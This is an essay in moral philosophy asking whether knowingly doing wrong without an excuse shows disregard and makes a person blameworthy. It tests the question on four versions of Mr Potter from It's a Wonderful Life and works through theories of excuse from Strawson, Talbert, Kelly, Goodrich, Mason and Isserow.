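# Does knowingly doing wrong without an excuse show disregard and justify blame?

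## The claim and the terms it uses

Moral philosophers use "blame" to mean a response to a person for something bad in what they did or in the attitudes behind it. The word also has a causal sense, which doesn't imply resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the example that Hurricane Hugo is to blame for destroying a harbour. Philosophers ask what interpersonal blame consists in and when it is fitting. People often accept one natural answer to the second question without noticing, which is that blame fits a person who knowingly does wrong without an excuse because that person has treated somebody else as mattering too little.

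The answer has two steps:

1. If someone knowingly does wrong without an excuse, that person shows disregard for others.
2. If someone shows disregard for others, that person is blameworthy.

Disregard means giving another person's claims or interests less weight than they deserve when deciding what to do. It includes both ill will, which is wanting the other person to suffer, and indifference. People are blameworthy for an act when blaming them for it would be fitting, whether or not anyone ought to voice the blame. Brink and Nelkin point out in *The Nature and Significance of Blame* that blaming a blameworthy person can be counterproductive, or hypocritical if the critic has done the same thing.

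The argument is valid if "disregard" means the same thing in both steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or show that the meaning changes. In the first step, the word is easily read as covering any act against a claim one knows about, while in the second it is easily read as something closer to contempt. The argument needs a single meaning that makes both steps true.

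The argument concludes only that knowingly doing wrong without an excuse is enough for blameworthiness. It implies nothing about people who do wrong unawares. One could also accept the conclusion but reject the argument from disregard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), some philosophers think that people who knowingly defy what they take morality to require incur a particular kind of culpability by the defiance itself. Their blameworthiness would then not depend on how they regard other people.

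### Wrong acts and blameworthy agents

"Wrong" applies to acts and "blameworthy" to the people who do them, and one judgement can be true without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had no good reason to do this to her, so the act was wrong, but he may or may not be blameworthy.

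If John started the treadmill to get Mary out of the path of a bullet, he has a justification, a consideration that makes the act not wrong. If he mistook the button for a light switch, the act is still wrong, but he has an excuse, which removes or reduces his blameworthiness. Most philosophers add that the mistake must not be his own fault, so the excuse is much weaker if he ignored a sign above the button. If John is three years old, he has an exemption, because a fact about him, and not just about this occasion, means that he is not a fit target for blame at all.

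Some philosophers also think that someone could be blameworthy for an act that was in fact permissible. Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman, for example, tie blameworthiness to whether people believe they are doing wrong. The two-step argument doesn't depend on whether this view is right, because it concerns people who really do wrong.

If an excuse is defined as whatever removes blameworthiness from a wrongdoer, then a wrongdoer with no excuse and no exemption is blameworthy by definition, and disregard plays no part in explaining why. The argument is substantive only if there is an independent way to tell what counts as an excuse, which theories of excuse are meant to provide.

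Exemptions raise a different difficulty. A small child may know that hitting his sister is wrong and have no excuse in the strict sense, but few people would hold him blameworthy as they would an adult. So "someone", in both steps, has to mean someone who can be blameworthy, and explaining what that requires takes a further theory.

### Mr Potter and the eight thousand dollars

Philosophers in this debate have borrowed an example from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946). Mr Potter is a rich and ruthless businessman in Bedford Falls, where George Bailey runs a small savings and loan business. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, brought Potter into the discussion as a man who believes his reprehensible business practices are aggressive but permissible. Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, discussed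 the film's central wrong, in which Potter keeps $8,000 that George's uncle Billy has mislaid. Potter expects and hopes that the loss will close the Baileys' business and get George prosecuted for fraud.

This report uses four versions of Potter to separate questions that the film combines. All four keep the same money and differ only in what goes on in their minds.

The indifferent Potter knows that keeping the money is wrong and does not care. The convinced Potter knows whose money it is and what its loss will do to George, but he thinks he may keep it because a man who is careless with cash has no right to complain when a shrewder rival keeps it. The reluctant Potter knows that keeping the money is wrong and hates doing it, but keeps it anyway because he wants the Baileys out of business. The mistaken Potter finds the money among his own papers and thinks it is his.

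That last case needs its final detail because if Potter merely did not know which neighbour had lost the money, he would still know that it belonged to somebody else, and that is most of what makes keeping it wrong.

The two-step argument is meant to cover the indifferent Potter. It does not cover the mistaken Potter, at least if his mistake was reasonable. The other two cases are harder. The reluctant Potter does seem to care, in some way, about the man he is ruining, which casts doubt on the first step. It is also unclear whether the convinced Potter acts "knowingly".

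### Strawson on resentment and its limits

Most explanations of why disregard would make blame fitting go back to *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture to the British Academy in which Strawson (1962) tried to reconcile two sides of a dispute about free will. One side held that blame and punishment would be unjustified if determinism were true. The other defended both practices by their good effects on behaviour. Strawson thought this defence left out something vital, and he looked for it in the feelings people have in their dealings with one another, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt.

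In his best-known example, someone treads on my hand. If they do it by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if they do it in contempt or from a wish to injure me, but I will feel resentment of a certain kind and degree only in the second case. I resent the attitude behind the injury, not just the pain. Philosophers now use "quality of will" to mean the regard or lack of regard for others that a person's conduct expresses. They also speak of reactive attitudes, which *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason 2013) describes as responses to good, ill or indifferent will.

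Resentment is the injured party's response to a wrong, indignation is the onlooker's, and guilt is the wrongdoer's. Strawson held that all three rest on the same demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill or regard, which we make of others on our own behalf, of others on behalf of third parties, and of ourselves on behalf of others. George resents Potter, the town is indignant on George's behalf, and the reluctant Potter, if he is honest with himself, feels guilty.

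An injury looks like a failure to show the regard we demand. Strawson sorted the pleas that can change our minds into two groups. The first includes "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it." Someone who makes such a plea doesn't challenge the agent's standing, but claims only that this injury was consistent with his having the regard we demand of him. The mistaken Potter can make such a plea. It can succeed without showing that the agent was full of goodwill, because Strawson allowed in a footnote that the agent's attitude need not be everything we ask for, so long as it is not one we demand that he not have.

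Strawson's first group does not exactly match the category of excuses. He included the person who has "reluctantly to cause the injury" for reasons that acceptably override the reluctance, and some people in that position have a justification, because they did the right thing. The example also shows why reluctance alone does not help the reluctant Potter, whose wish to be rid of a competitor is not a good enough reason to override it.

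Pleas in the second group change how we see the agent. Strawson passed quickly over temporary conditions, such as acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, and gave more attention to "He's only a child" and to severe mental disorder. These pleas are exemptions, and they tend to make us give up resentment for what he called the objective attitude, in which we see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. We can fight with someone we see only in this way, but we cannot quarrel with him. Strawson admitted that his contrast was crude. Parents take neither attitude purely towards young children, and they shift gradually from the objective attitude towards the other as the child grows up.

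The second step of the argument gets most of its appeal from this view. If resentment is by nature a response to disregard, then disregard makes resentment fitting, much as danger makes fear fitting. The view also limits the step to agents from whom we can sensibly demand regard. Pamela Hieronymi, among others, has pressed the question of whether disregard in such an agent is enough to make blame fair to him.

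### What blame is

Strawson wrote far more about resentment than about blame itself, and philosophers disagree about how the two are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame surveys the main views, which differ on what George would have to do, on learning the truth, to blame Potter.

On one view, George need only make a judgement to blame Potter. Hieronymi has argued that blame gets its force from the judgement that the other person showed ill will, which stings because people care what others think of their wills. The usual objection is that a crony of Potter's could make the same judgement and admire him for it. R. Jay Wallace holds that George must feel resentment, or indignation if he were a bystander. George Sher objects that people seem able to blame Nero, or someone they love, without any such feeling.

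On T. M. Scanlon's account, George blames Potter when he judges that Potter has impaired their relationship and revises his own attitudes and intentions accordingly, for instance by no longer trusting him. Wallace complained that this "leaves the blame out of blame", because George could do all of it without any reproach. Others, including Talbert and Angela Smith, take blame to be a form of protest. By blaming Potter, George challenges the idea that his interests can be dismissed. But people often keep their blame to themselves, and it is odd to call something a protest if nobody hears it.

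Brink and Nelkin try to account for all of this by separating the core of blame from its usual expressions. The core is an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that the person is blameworthy. Resentment, rebukes and demands for apology normally express this attitude, but any of them may be missing in a given case.

The choice among these views affects how much needs to be proved in the second step. If blaming Potter is just judging that he showed ill will, then his ill will makes the judgement correct, and little more is needed to justify the blame. If blame involves anger or burdens its target, it is reasonable to require more than accuracy, because a person might show disregard and still have a complaint about being the target of that anger.

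### Two senses of "knowingly"

The first step is about someone who *knowingly* does wrong. This can mean that the person knows the wrong-making facts, the ordinary facts that make the act wrong, such as that the money is Billy's to deposit and that George will suffer from its loss. Philosophers call this awareness *de re* of the act's moral significance. It can also mean that the person knows that the act is wrong, which they call awareness *de dicto*. Talbert distinguishes two kinds of ignorance in the same way. A doctor who does not realise that a treatment will harm her patient is circumstantially ignorant, while one who sees nothing wrong in deliberately giving patients the wrong treatment is morally ignorant.

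The four Potters divide as follows.

| | Knows the wrong-making facts | Believes that keeping the money is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent Potter | Yes | Yes |
| Reluctant Potter | Yes | Yes |
| Convinced Potter | Yes | No |
| Mistaken Potter | No | No |

"Knows" is a little too strong in either sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Gideon Rosen in which a man named Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he had no good reason to trust the label, and his belief that it was arsenic was true but was not knowledge. He seems as blameworthy as if he had known. Many philosophers therefore require only belief, so witting wrongdoing is doing something while believing that it is wrong.

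Witting wrongdoing covers more than akrasia, which is acting against one's own present judgement of what one ought to do, all things considered. The indifferent Potter believes that keeping the money is morally wrong, but he may also believe that morality is a poor reason to pass up such a chance. If so, he is doing what he thinks he has most reason to do, so he is not akratic. The reluctant Potter may well be akratic, since he could sincerely think that he ought to hand the money back and still keep it.

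If "knowingly" requires only knowing the facts, the first step covers the convinced Potter and many others who do harm with a clear conscience, but if it requires believing that the act is wrong, the step covers far fewer people. The philosophers who brought these cases into the debate disagree about which matters for blame. Talbert argues that George can justify his resentment by pointing out that Potter deliberately injured him for gain, whatever Potter thinks about the morality of doing so. Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse the convinced Potter unless his moral ignorance results from an earlier act that he knew was wrong.

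The grounds for the first step also change. With the convinced Potter, the case for disregard has to rest on how little weight he gave to George's ruin when he knew it was coming. With the indifferent and reluctant Potters, it can also rest on the fact that both men recognised George's claim against them and overrode it. But that recognition is harder for anyone else to establish than knowledge of the facts. George might discover that Potter took pains to hide the money, as the convinced Potter would also have done. FitzPatrick counts concealment as good evidence that people knew they were doing wrong, but grants that someone who thinks his conduct justified may hide it merely because he expects others to disagree.

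## What an excuse is and how it removes blame

If we define excuses by their effect on blame, there is a much shorter route to the conclusion of the two-step argument:

1. An excuse is whatever makes a wrongdoer not blameworthy.
2. Potter did wrong and has no excuse.
3. So Potter is blameworthy.

This reasoning is correct but uninformative, because it would work just as well if bad weather were the only excuse for theft. The definition also undermines the longer argument, whose first step is about people who knowingly do wrong "without an excuse". If that phrase just means that they are blameworthy, the first step assumes the conclusion.

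Philosophers often describe excuses by their effect on blame. Van Loon (2023), in *The Grounds of Excuses*, quotes several such descriptions, for instance that excuses can make pity appropriate instead of anger. These descriptions may all be true, but a theory of excuses also has to identify which facts have this effect.

An account of excuses also has to allow for partial excuses and for apparent excuses that fail because of what the person did earlier, as Isserow (2024) points out in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*. In her example, Linda puts on lipstick while driving and hits a child she hasn't noticed. Her ignorance doesn't excuse her, because it results from a choice for which she was responsible.

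### Three theories of excuse

Strawson's remarks on pleas like "He didn't know" suggest that excuses work by showing that the injury did not come from ill will or indifference. R. Jay Wallace built a theory on this idea. According to Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?*, Wallace even holds that a person with an excuse has done nothing impermissible. Kelly objects that this conflates two judgements we usually keep apart, one about the act and one about the agent. Wallace's claim also conflicts with the ordinary idea that an excuse leaves the act wrong. But one can reject that claim and keep the rest of his theory.

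If having an excuse just means that one's will was not bad, then a wrongdoer without an excuse has a bad will by definition. The first step of the two-step argument, from unexcused wrongdoing to disregard, becomes trivial, and the argument depends entirely on the second step, from disregard to blame.

More recent theories in this family try to say what makes a will not bad. Paulina Sliwa thinks it is a morally adequate intention. The University of Cambridge's summary of her research gives the example of a defendant who pleads duress or provocation. He had an adequate intention, but fear or anger made him lose the self-control he needed to act on it. This seems right for someone who panics, but a person can also calmly decide to give in to a threat because it isn't worth resisting. Morgan (2025) argues in *The Power of Care* that people sometimes have an excuse when their intention was neutral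 or even bad, and that they are excused because they cared as they ought to. Caring about people as one ought is very close to not disregarding them, so Morgan's theory also makes the first step nearly trivial.

Brink and Nelkin instead argue that an excuse shows that someone lacked a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong, either because their capacity to recognise and act on reasons was impaired or because of their situation. Their account includes nothing about the person's attitude to anyone, so it leaves open whether people who do wrong without an excuse always show disregard.

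Kelly's own theory begins with people who do show disregard but whom we hesitate to blame, or to blame fully. She mentions a parent under strain who yells at a child, a prison inmate who brutalises another to avoid looking weak, and a soldier who shoots a civilian on a superior's orders. All of them act intentionally and for reasons we can criticise. Kelly thinks they are excused, to the extent that they are, because it would be unfair to expect them to overcome the obstacles they faced to acting well. Such obstacles make compassion appropriate, although nobody has a duty to feel it.

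Kelly compares this separation between judging acts and judging agents to tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. A court can find that a defendant wrongfully harmed someone and owes damages, even if the defendant meant well. Similarly, Kelly judges acts by whether the agent could justify them to the people they affect, and she judges agents by what we could fairly expect of them. The victim can therefore insist that the act was wrong while granting that the agent had an excuse.

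Kelly rejects the explanation that the strained parent was unable to do better. The parent has a good general capacity to respond to moral reasons, so a theory based only on general capacities can't account for the excuse. If we ask instead whether the parent could have responded to these reasons at that moment, Kelly thinks we can rarely tell an incapacity from a capacity that the person failed to use. A sceptic could then claim an excuse for almost anyone.

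This is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide whom to blame, but it isn't clearly an objection to the capacity theory of what excuses *are*. There might be a fact about whether the parent could have held back, even if nobody can discover it. Kelly's theory also risks being circular. If "we could fairly expect him to do better" means only that he would be blameworthy for not doing better, the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. She avoids this by tying fairness to the burdens that people in general have to bear, and by asking us not to hold others to a standard we couldn't confidently meet ourselves. We can then examine something other than blameworthiness, though this still takes a good deal of judgement.

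Kelly also raises doubts about the conclusion of the two-step argument. She accepts that a wrongdoer without an excuse is blameworthy if blame means something like disappointment, loss of trust and a change in the relationship, but not if blame is retributive, meaning that he deserves to suffer for what he did. Retributive blame seems to require that he could have acted well, and on her theory the lack of an excuse establishes only that we could reasonably expect him to act well.

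### Accident, ignorance, duress and compulsion

Four cases show how these theories differ in practice. The first two come from *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023). In the first, an accident, Beth is walking carefully but trips on an uneven pavement, falls into a puddle and splashes a passer-by. In the second, a case of ignorance of fact, Erwin presses a friend's doorbell, as he has often done before, without knowing that someone has wired it to a bomb thousands of miles away. The bomb kills dozens of people.

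As an example of duress, suppose a gangster threatens to break the arm of Potter's clerk unless he hides the $8,000. Avoiding a broken arm perhaps doesn't justify sending George to prison, so assume the clerk acts wrongly when he hides the money. As an example of compulsion, suppose a kleptomaniac takes the money while struggling not to.

| | The will was not bad (Strawson, Wallace) | No fair opportunity (Brink and Nelkin) | Too much to expect (Kelly) |
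|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: Beth | Excuse: she meant no harm | Excuse: she had no control over her fall | Awkward: she faced no obstacle to good motives |
| Ignorance: Erwin | Excuse: he only wanted to see his friend | Excuse: he had no way to find out about the bomb | Excuse: nobody could expect him to foresee the deaths |
| Duress: the clerk | Depends on whether fear made him discount George's ruin | Excuse if the threat left him no fair chance to refuse | Excuse if most people would have given in |
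| Compulsion: the kleptomaniac | Excuse if the urge does not reflect his regard for George | Excuse if he could not act on the reasons he recognised | Excuse if the urge was too much to expect him to resist |

The theories based on the will work best for Beth and Erwin, and Kelly's works best for the clerk and the kleptomaniac. This may not count against Kelly's theory, since she claims only that excuses do not *necessarily* show an absence of ill will. The capacity theory gives a plausible answer in all four cases, but it relies on words like "could", which are hard to define.

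When someone does wrong by accident or from ignorance, the wrongdoing doesn't show disregard. Beth did not give the passer-by too little weight, because she wasn't choosing between the passer-by and anything else. But the two-step argument is about people who *knowingly* do wrong, and neither Beth nor Erwin did that. The excuses that matter to the argument are therefore those someone can have while knowingly doing wrong.

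Duress can block either the step from knowing wrongdoing to disregard or the step from disregard to blame. If the clerk gives George's ruin its full weight but cannot face having his arm broken, he hasn't shown disregard. If fear makes him push George out of his mind, he has given George less weight than he should, so any excuse he still has must block the second step. Compulsion can also block either step. The kleptomaniac who struggles against the urge may have full regard for George. Another may no longer care whom he steals from but be just as unable to stop.

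If people in the clerk's position can show disregard and still have a full excuse, then the second step of the argument is false, because it implies that everyone who shows disregard is blameworthy. We can fix this by limiting the step to people who show disregard *and have no excuse*. The argument is still valid, since its conclusion is only about people without an excuse. But disregard by itself is then no longer enough for blameworthiness, and the revised step has content only if we have an independent theory of excuses.

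### Excuses that come from the situation

Isserow argues that pressures more ordinary than duress and compulsion can also excuse people, at least in part. In one pair of cases, Jack is celebrating his promotion when a colleague, John, remarks that he got it only because the boss finds him sexy, and Jack laughs it off. Jill gets the same remark at her own celebration, but John and her other colleagues have been saying such things to her for a long time, and she takes off her shoe and throws it at his head. In another pair, a dog-walker who would normally clean up after her dog leaves the mess on a neighbour's lawn because her boss has just phoned and threatened to sack her, and she is close to panic.

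Isserow explains these cases by two familiar conditions on responsibility. People must have enough control over what they do, and they must know, in some sense, what they are doing. Jill's rage reduced her control. A jogger whose mind is on a sick relative fails the second condition when she runs past an old man struggling to pick up his wallet, because she looks at him without taking in that he needs help.

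Jill's loss of control matters because, in Isserow's view, simply giving in to temptation would have made her behaviour understandable but wouldn't have excused it. Sliwa agrees. Sidney Sussex College's *What's your excuse?* quotes her as saying that appeals to weakness of will, such as "I just couldn't resist", will never work. So the reluctant Potter cannot excuse himself by saying that $8,000 was a lot of money. He would have to show that he was unable to act on his better judgement, and nothing in the story suggests that he was unable to.

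Jill's case also raises a difficulty for theories that explain every excuse by good will. When she throws the shoe, she presumably wants it to hit John. A defender of these theories could reply that her momentary anger doesn't reflect how much she cares about his safety, but would then need a way to decide which of her attitudes count. Isserow avoids the question because she takes people to be blameworthy when they are responsible for wrongdoing, and explains responsibility by control and knowledge, without appeal to disregard. If she is right, someone could believe that unexcused wrongdoing is blameworthy without accepting either step of the two-step argument.

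Isserow's main concern is that we are bad at noticing excuses of this kind in other people, and she draws on psychological research into how people explain behaviour. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris randomly assigned speakers to argue for or against Fidel Castro. Listeners who knew this still took the speakers to believe what they said. In 1997, Kassin and Sukel found that mock jurors inferred guilt from confessions they knew were coerced. In a 2021 study by Flick and Schweitzer, people who imagined having a car accident were more likely to blame the situation when driving conditions were bad. When they imagined someone else having the accident, they tended to blame the driver whatever the conditions.

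The first two experiments are about what people infer from speeches and confessions, not excuses, so they support Isserow's point only indirectly. The driving study supports it more directly. Isserow also reports that a 2006 meta-analysis by Malle cast doubt on the general claim that we explain our own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by their characters. The pattern holds up better for bad behaviour, which is what matters here. These findings suggest that we should often be less sure than we are that a stranger has no excuse, but they don't bear on whether people who do wrong without an excuse are blameworthy.

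### Goodrich's Sparse Theory

Two philosophers could agree about which facts excuse people and still disagree about why anyone is blameworthy. Goodrich illustrates this with a case he adapts from Holly Smith. Anne is training to be a lifeguard and slips out for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. While she is gone, the class learns a CPR procedure for infants. Later, on duty, Anne pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have lived if she had used the infant procedure.

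Anne is clearly blameworthy for slipping out. Is she also blameworthy for failing to save the infant? Smith's account, as Goodrich states it, implies that she isn't. Smith holds that someone is culpable for an act, which here means the same as blameworthy, because of three facts together:

1. The act, or the attempt, was objectively wrong.
2. The person had a reprehensible set of desires and aversions.
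3. Those desires and aversions gave rise to the act.

By the time Anne was kneeling beside the pool, she wanted only to save a life. She had bad motives on the day she slipped out, but that doesn't show she still had them at the pool. Anyone who claims that the earlier motives carry over to the later act has to explain how, and Goodrich doubts that anyone has done so without assuming that Anne is to blame.

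He thinks that Anne *is* blameworthy to some degree for the infant's death, and he tries to show that this is compatible with a person's will mattering to blame. He does this by changing where the will enters the explanation. According to his Sparse Theory, someone is sometimes culpable for an act because the act, or the attempt, was morally wrong. Bad motives need not be part of that explanation. Their role is in a separate theory of excuses.

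Goodrich compares this to lighting a match. Striking the match explains why it lights. The oxygen in the room is only a background condition, even though the match wouldn't have lit without it. In Goodrich's theory, the wrong act explains the blame, as the striking explains the flame, and the absence of an excuse is a background condition, like the oxygen. In Smith's theory, a bad will is part of what explains the blame.

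Goodrich also argues that excuses are *undercutting* defeaters, not *rebutting* ones. A rebutting defeater outweighs a reason but leaves it in place, as when I have a reason to go to a party and a better reason to stay at home. An undercutting defeater removes the reason. Erwin did something terrible when he pressed the doorbell, at least in the sense that it killed dozens of people. If his excuse merely outweighed our reason to blame him, we would still have some reason to blame him, and Goodrich finds it plausible that we have no reason to.

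On this theory, a fact must meet two conditions to count as an excuse. It must be about a motive that led to the wrong act and had morally acceptable content, and no further fact may defeat its power to excuse. Anne's wish to save the infant meets the first condition. But she did not know the right procedure because of an earlier act that showed too little concern for people's lives, and the same concern made it wrong to let the infant die. This partly defeats her excuse. Goodrich takes the requirement that the concern lacking in the earlier act match the one that made the later act wrong from work by Philip Robichaud and Jan Willem Wieland.

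Because excuses can be partly defeated, blameworthiness comes in degrees. In a simplified form of Goodrich's model, let *R* be the strength of the reason to blame someone for a wrong act, and let *e* be the share of a full excuse that the person still has. Then

blameworthiness = *R* × (1 − *e*).

If nothing defeats Anne's excuse, *e* is 1 and she isn't blameworthy for the death. If her earlier conduct takes away 70 per cent of the excuse, *e* is 0.3 and she bears 0.7 of the blame that the act would otherwise merit. Goodrich suggests that she should lose the excuse in proportion to how blameworthy she was for slipping out, which depends on the risk she took. She would lose much more of it if she had thought there was a 50 per cent chance of missing lifesaving information than if she had thought the chance was one in a thousand. The formula shows that partial blame makes sense within the theory,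 but it doesn't provide a way to measure any of these quantities.

Goodrich offers a case about praise as independent support. Saintly Jack wants to do as much good as possible, and careful research convinces him, correctly, that he will help the most people if he trains himself to act only from selfish motives. Later he saves a drowning woman because he hopes for a reward. Goodrich thinks Jack deserves a little more praise for the rescue than a man who was always selfish would. Smith's account, applied to praise, implies that he does not. I doubt many readers will find this case decisive. Someone who sides with Smith can reply that we admire Jack for his earlier decision and not for the rescue, just as we blame Anne for slipping out and not for the death.

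On Smith's account, the indifferent Potter is blameworthy partly *because* he is indifferent to George. If Goodrich's Sparse Theory is right, keeping the money can be enough to make Potter blameworthy, and his indifference matters because it leaves him without an acceptable motive that could excuse him. Both steps of the two-step argument might then be true of Potter, who would show disregard and be blameworthy, but the argument would be wrong to explain his blameworthiness by his disregard.

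Goodrich doesn't commit to quite so strong a view. He is tempted by the simpler view that wrongness is always the only ground of blame, but he allows that a murderer's malice might be a further ground, sufficient without the wrongness of the act. His theory of excuses is also unfinished in the part most important for the two-step argument. He discusses only people who are ignorant of ordinary facts, and his two conditions are necessary for an excuse but not sufficient. We therefore can't use them to determine whether a person who knowingly steals to pay for a sick child's treatment has an excuse, though the motive is certainly acceptable.

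### Defining wrongness in terms of blame

Even with an independent theory of excuses, the claim might still lack content, because the idea of blame could already be part of what we mean by "wrong". Samuel Mason (2023) defends such an analysis in *Morality and Blame*. He names Mill, Gibbard and Darwall among the philosophers who have held similar views, though he thinks Darwall may have meant only that the two concepts illuminate each other. On Mason's analysis, an act is morally wrong if and only if it violates standards that a person would be blameworthy for violating without a moral excuse. The blame he has in mind is guilt, resentment or, above all, indignation.

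If Mason is right, the meaning of "wrong" implies that people who do wrong without an excuse are blameworthy, so we can again reach the conclusion without mentioning disregard. The analysis is still informative because it separates moral standards from others. Someone who gambles away his own savings may violate standards of prudence, but on this analysis he hasn't done anything morally wrong if indignation would be inappropriate.

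The analysis is hard to combine with the Sparse Theory. Goodrich explains blameworthiness in terms of wrongness, while Mason explains wrongness in terms of when people would be blameworthy, so combining them seems circular. Goodrich mentions a variant that would avoid this, on which blame is grounded in the facts that make an act wrong rather than in its wrongness. Potter would then be blameworthy because he kept money that wasn't his and ruined George, and those facts don't depend on any definition of "wrong".

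The usual complaint about analyses like Mason's is that, taken on their own, they are circular. Suppose that indignation involves the thought that someone has acted wrongly, and that an emotion is fitting when the thought it involves is true. Then to call an act wrong is to say that indignation at it would be fitting, which is just to say that the act is wrong.

Mason rejects both suppositions. He argues that emotions can be unfitting even when they represent their objects accurately. Someone might see correctly that something is only mildly dangerous and still be so desperate to get away from it that his fear is out of proportion. So whether an emotion fits depends partly on what it motivates us to do. Mason then compares indignation with resentment. Bianca can fittingly resent her friend Carl for not keeping in touch, although Carl has done nothing morally wrong, so resentment need not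 involve the thought of wrongness. Mason thinks indignation differs from resentment only in being an onlooker's response, so it need not involve that thought either. Its aim, on his view, is to get the offender to feel guilty and make amends.

Mason explains making amends by the damage it repairs. Amends can compensate for material harm, restore trust, and take back the act's message that the standards it violated, or the people it hurt, don't matter. This explanation avoids the circularity that would return if we could explain making amends only as what people ought to do after acting wrongly.

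This seems a good reply to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't supply the theory of excuses that the two-step argument needs. Mason describes a moral excuse as something that shows an agent doesn't meet the conditions for being eligible for blame on a particular occasion, and he deliberately takes no side on what those conditions are. His account of amends brings back something like disregard, since the message that George doesn't matter is just what an indifferent Potter would believe. But the clerk who hides the money because he is terrified of the gangster may send George the same message without believing it.

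## Why knowingly doing wrong seems to show disregard

The terrified clerk may treat George as if he didn't matter without believing it, so how people treat others doesn't always match how they regard them. But the indifferent Potter knows that keeping the $8,000 is wrong and will ruin George, nobody is threatening him, and he keeps it because he wants to. It is hard to see how he could do that while giving George's interests the weight they deserve. The first step of the two-step argument extends this judgment from Potter to everyone who knowingly does wrong without an excuse.

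### Talbert's argument from expressed judgements

Talbert explains George's resentment by the judgement that Potter's conduct reveals, namely that George's welfare is unimportant compared with what Potter is after. If someone had coerced Potter, or if Potter had thought he was acting in George's best interests, George would have no grounds for resentment. We can set out the reasoning in five claims:

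1. Potter knew that keeping the money would ruin George.
2. He kept it deliberately, and would have returned it if he had seen a decisive reason to.
3. So he judged, at least implicitly, that George's ruin was not a decisive reason to return it.
4. George's ruin *was* a decisive reason to return it.
5. So Potter gave George's welfare less weight than it deserved.

The first claim separates Potter from people who do harm because something slips their minds. Angela Smith has argued that what we fail to notice often indicates what we don't care about. If I never notice that my music is too loud for you, I probably don't take your needs very seriously. Talbert largely agrees, but he thinks some parents who have left a child in a hot car were as concerned for the child as morality requires and forgot anyway. Such a lapse can't explain Potter's conduct, because he knew what would happen to George.

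The second claim is about control. Talbert would not attribute the judgement to someone acting under a compulsion, because their behaviour isn't under the kind of control needed to express a judgement. Nor would he attribute it to a wild animal that mauled George, since it makes little sense to say the animal thinks George's injuries don't matter. The reluctant Potter is a more troublesome exception, because he sees a decisive reason to return the money but keeps it anyway.

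The third claim includes the word "implicitly" because Potter need not have told himself that George doesn't count. Talbert thinks that when people know what an act will lead to and do it anyway, we can usually credit them with some view of how that result bears on whether to do it. That view may be a good one, as when a dentist knows that an injection will hurt and correctly judges that the pain is worth it.

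So the argument also needs the fourth claim, as two of Talbert's examples show. A woman who injures an attacker in self-defence acts on the judgement that she may overlook the attacker's objections, and she is right. Someone who pulls up a plant may be acting on the judgement that plants have no standing to object to their treatment, and that seems right too. Overlooking someone's interests is disregard only if the person had a claim to more consideration. In the two-step argument, the wrongness of the act is supposed to guarantee that the person had such a claim.

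Potter's malice makes him an extreme example, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Talbert applies the same reasoning to Gideon Rosen's fictional character Bill, who tells his wife a self-serving lie. Bill knows that lying to her is wrong, but he thinks that moral considerations carry some weight without generally settling what he should do. He doesn't want to hurt her, but he is willing to overlook her interest in not being lied to when it conflicts with what he wants. Talbert thinks she has good grounds to blame him when she finds out.

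None of the five claims mentions whether Potter believed he was doing wrong, so they also apply to the convinced Potter. If the argument succeeds, knowing the facts that make an act wrong is enough to show disregard. The first step is then true in either sense of "knowingly" for people whose conduct follows their judgements.

### Scanlon on the meaning of an act

The same outward act can show different attitudes. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means. An act's *meaning* is the significance for others of the agent's willingness to act in that way, and it depends on the agent's reasons in a way that permissibility does not. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of the book, Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only because it will bring good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but the man he spares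 has learned that his agony would not have stopped the tyrant.

As Michelle Mason explains in *Blame: Taking it Seriously* (2011), an act's meaning in this sense is the significance that someone has *reason* to assign to it, given why the agent did it and how the two of them are related, and not just whatever the victim reads into it. She adapts Scanlon's example of Joe, who makes cruel jokes about a friend at a party. The friend is hurt but at first unsure what the jokes mean, partly because of the "personal and chemical influences" at work that night. If Joe was drunk and would have mocked anyone, the jokes mean less for the friendship than if he had been waiting for a chance to humiliate this friend in particular.

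The tyrant shows disregard without doing anything impermissible, so disregard is not just another name for wrongdoing. The first step therefore makes a substantive claim, which still needs support. If permissibility and meaning can vary independently, an impermissible act might have an innocent meaning, as Erwin's did when he pressed the doorbell. The first step implies that this never happens when the wrongdoer knows what he is doing and has no excuse. Scanlon's distinction can't establish that, but Talbert's argument might, because it connects the agent's knowledge of the harm to the reasons on which he acted.

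Mason tests the connection between doing wrong and showing disregard with a case. Joan, an excellent swimmer, sees Jack stumble drunk into a swimming pool. Jack abused Joan's daughter Marcy for years and escaped punishment by hiring the best lawyer in the county. Joan can't bring herself to go in after him, but she helps save his life by alerting someone else. Marcy vows never to forgive her. Mason argues that saving Jack can have a terrible meaning for Marcy even if morality requires it.

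Suppose instead that Joan tells nobody and lets Jack drown out of loyalty to Marcy, while believing that she ought to help him. Scanlon holds that we owe life-saving help even to the vicious, and if he is right, Joan knowingly does wrong. She counts Jack's life for less than her daughter's feelings, though she acts out of love and may agonise over the choice. If that is wrong because of what she owes to Jack, she counts his life for too little. So the first step can still hold in this case, provided that disregard for someone doesn't have to involve contempt or even coldness.

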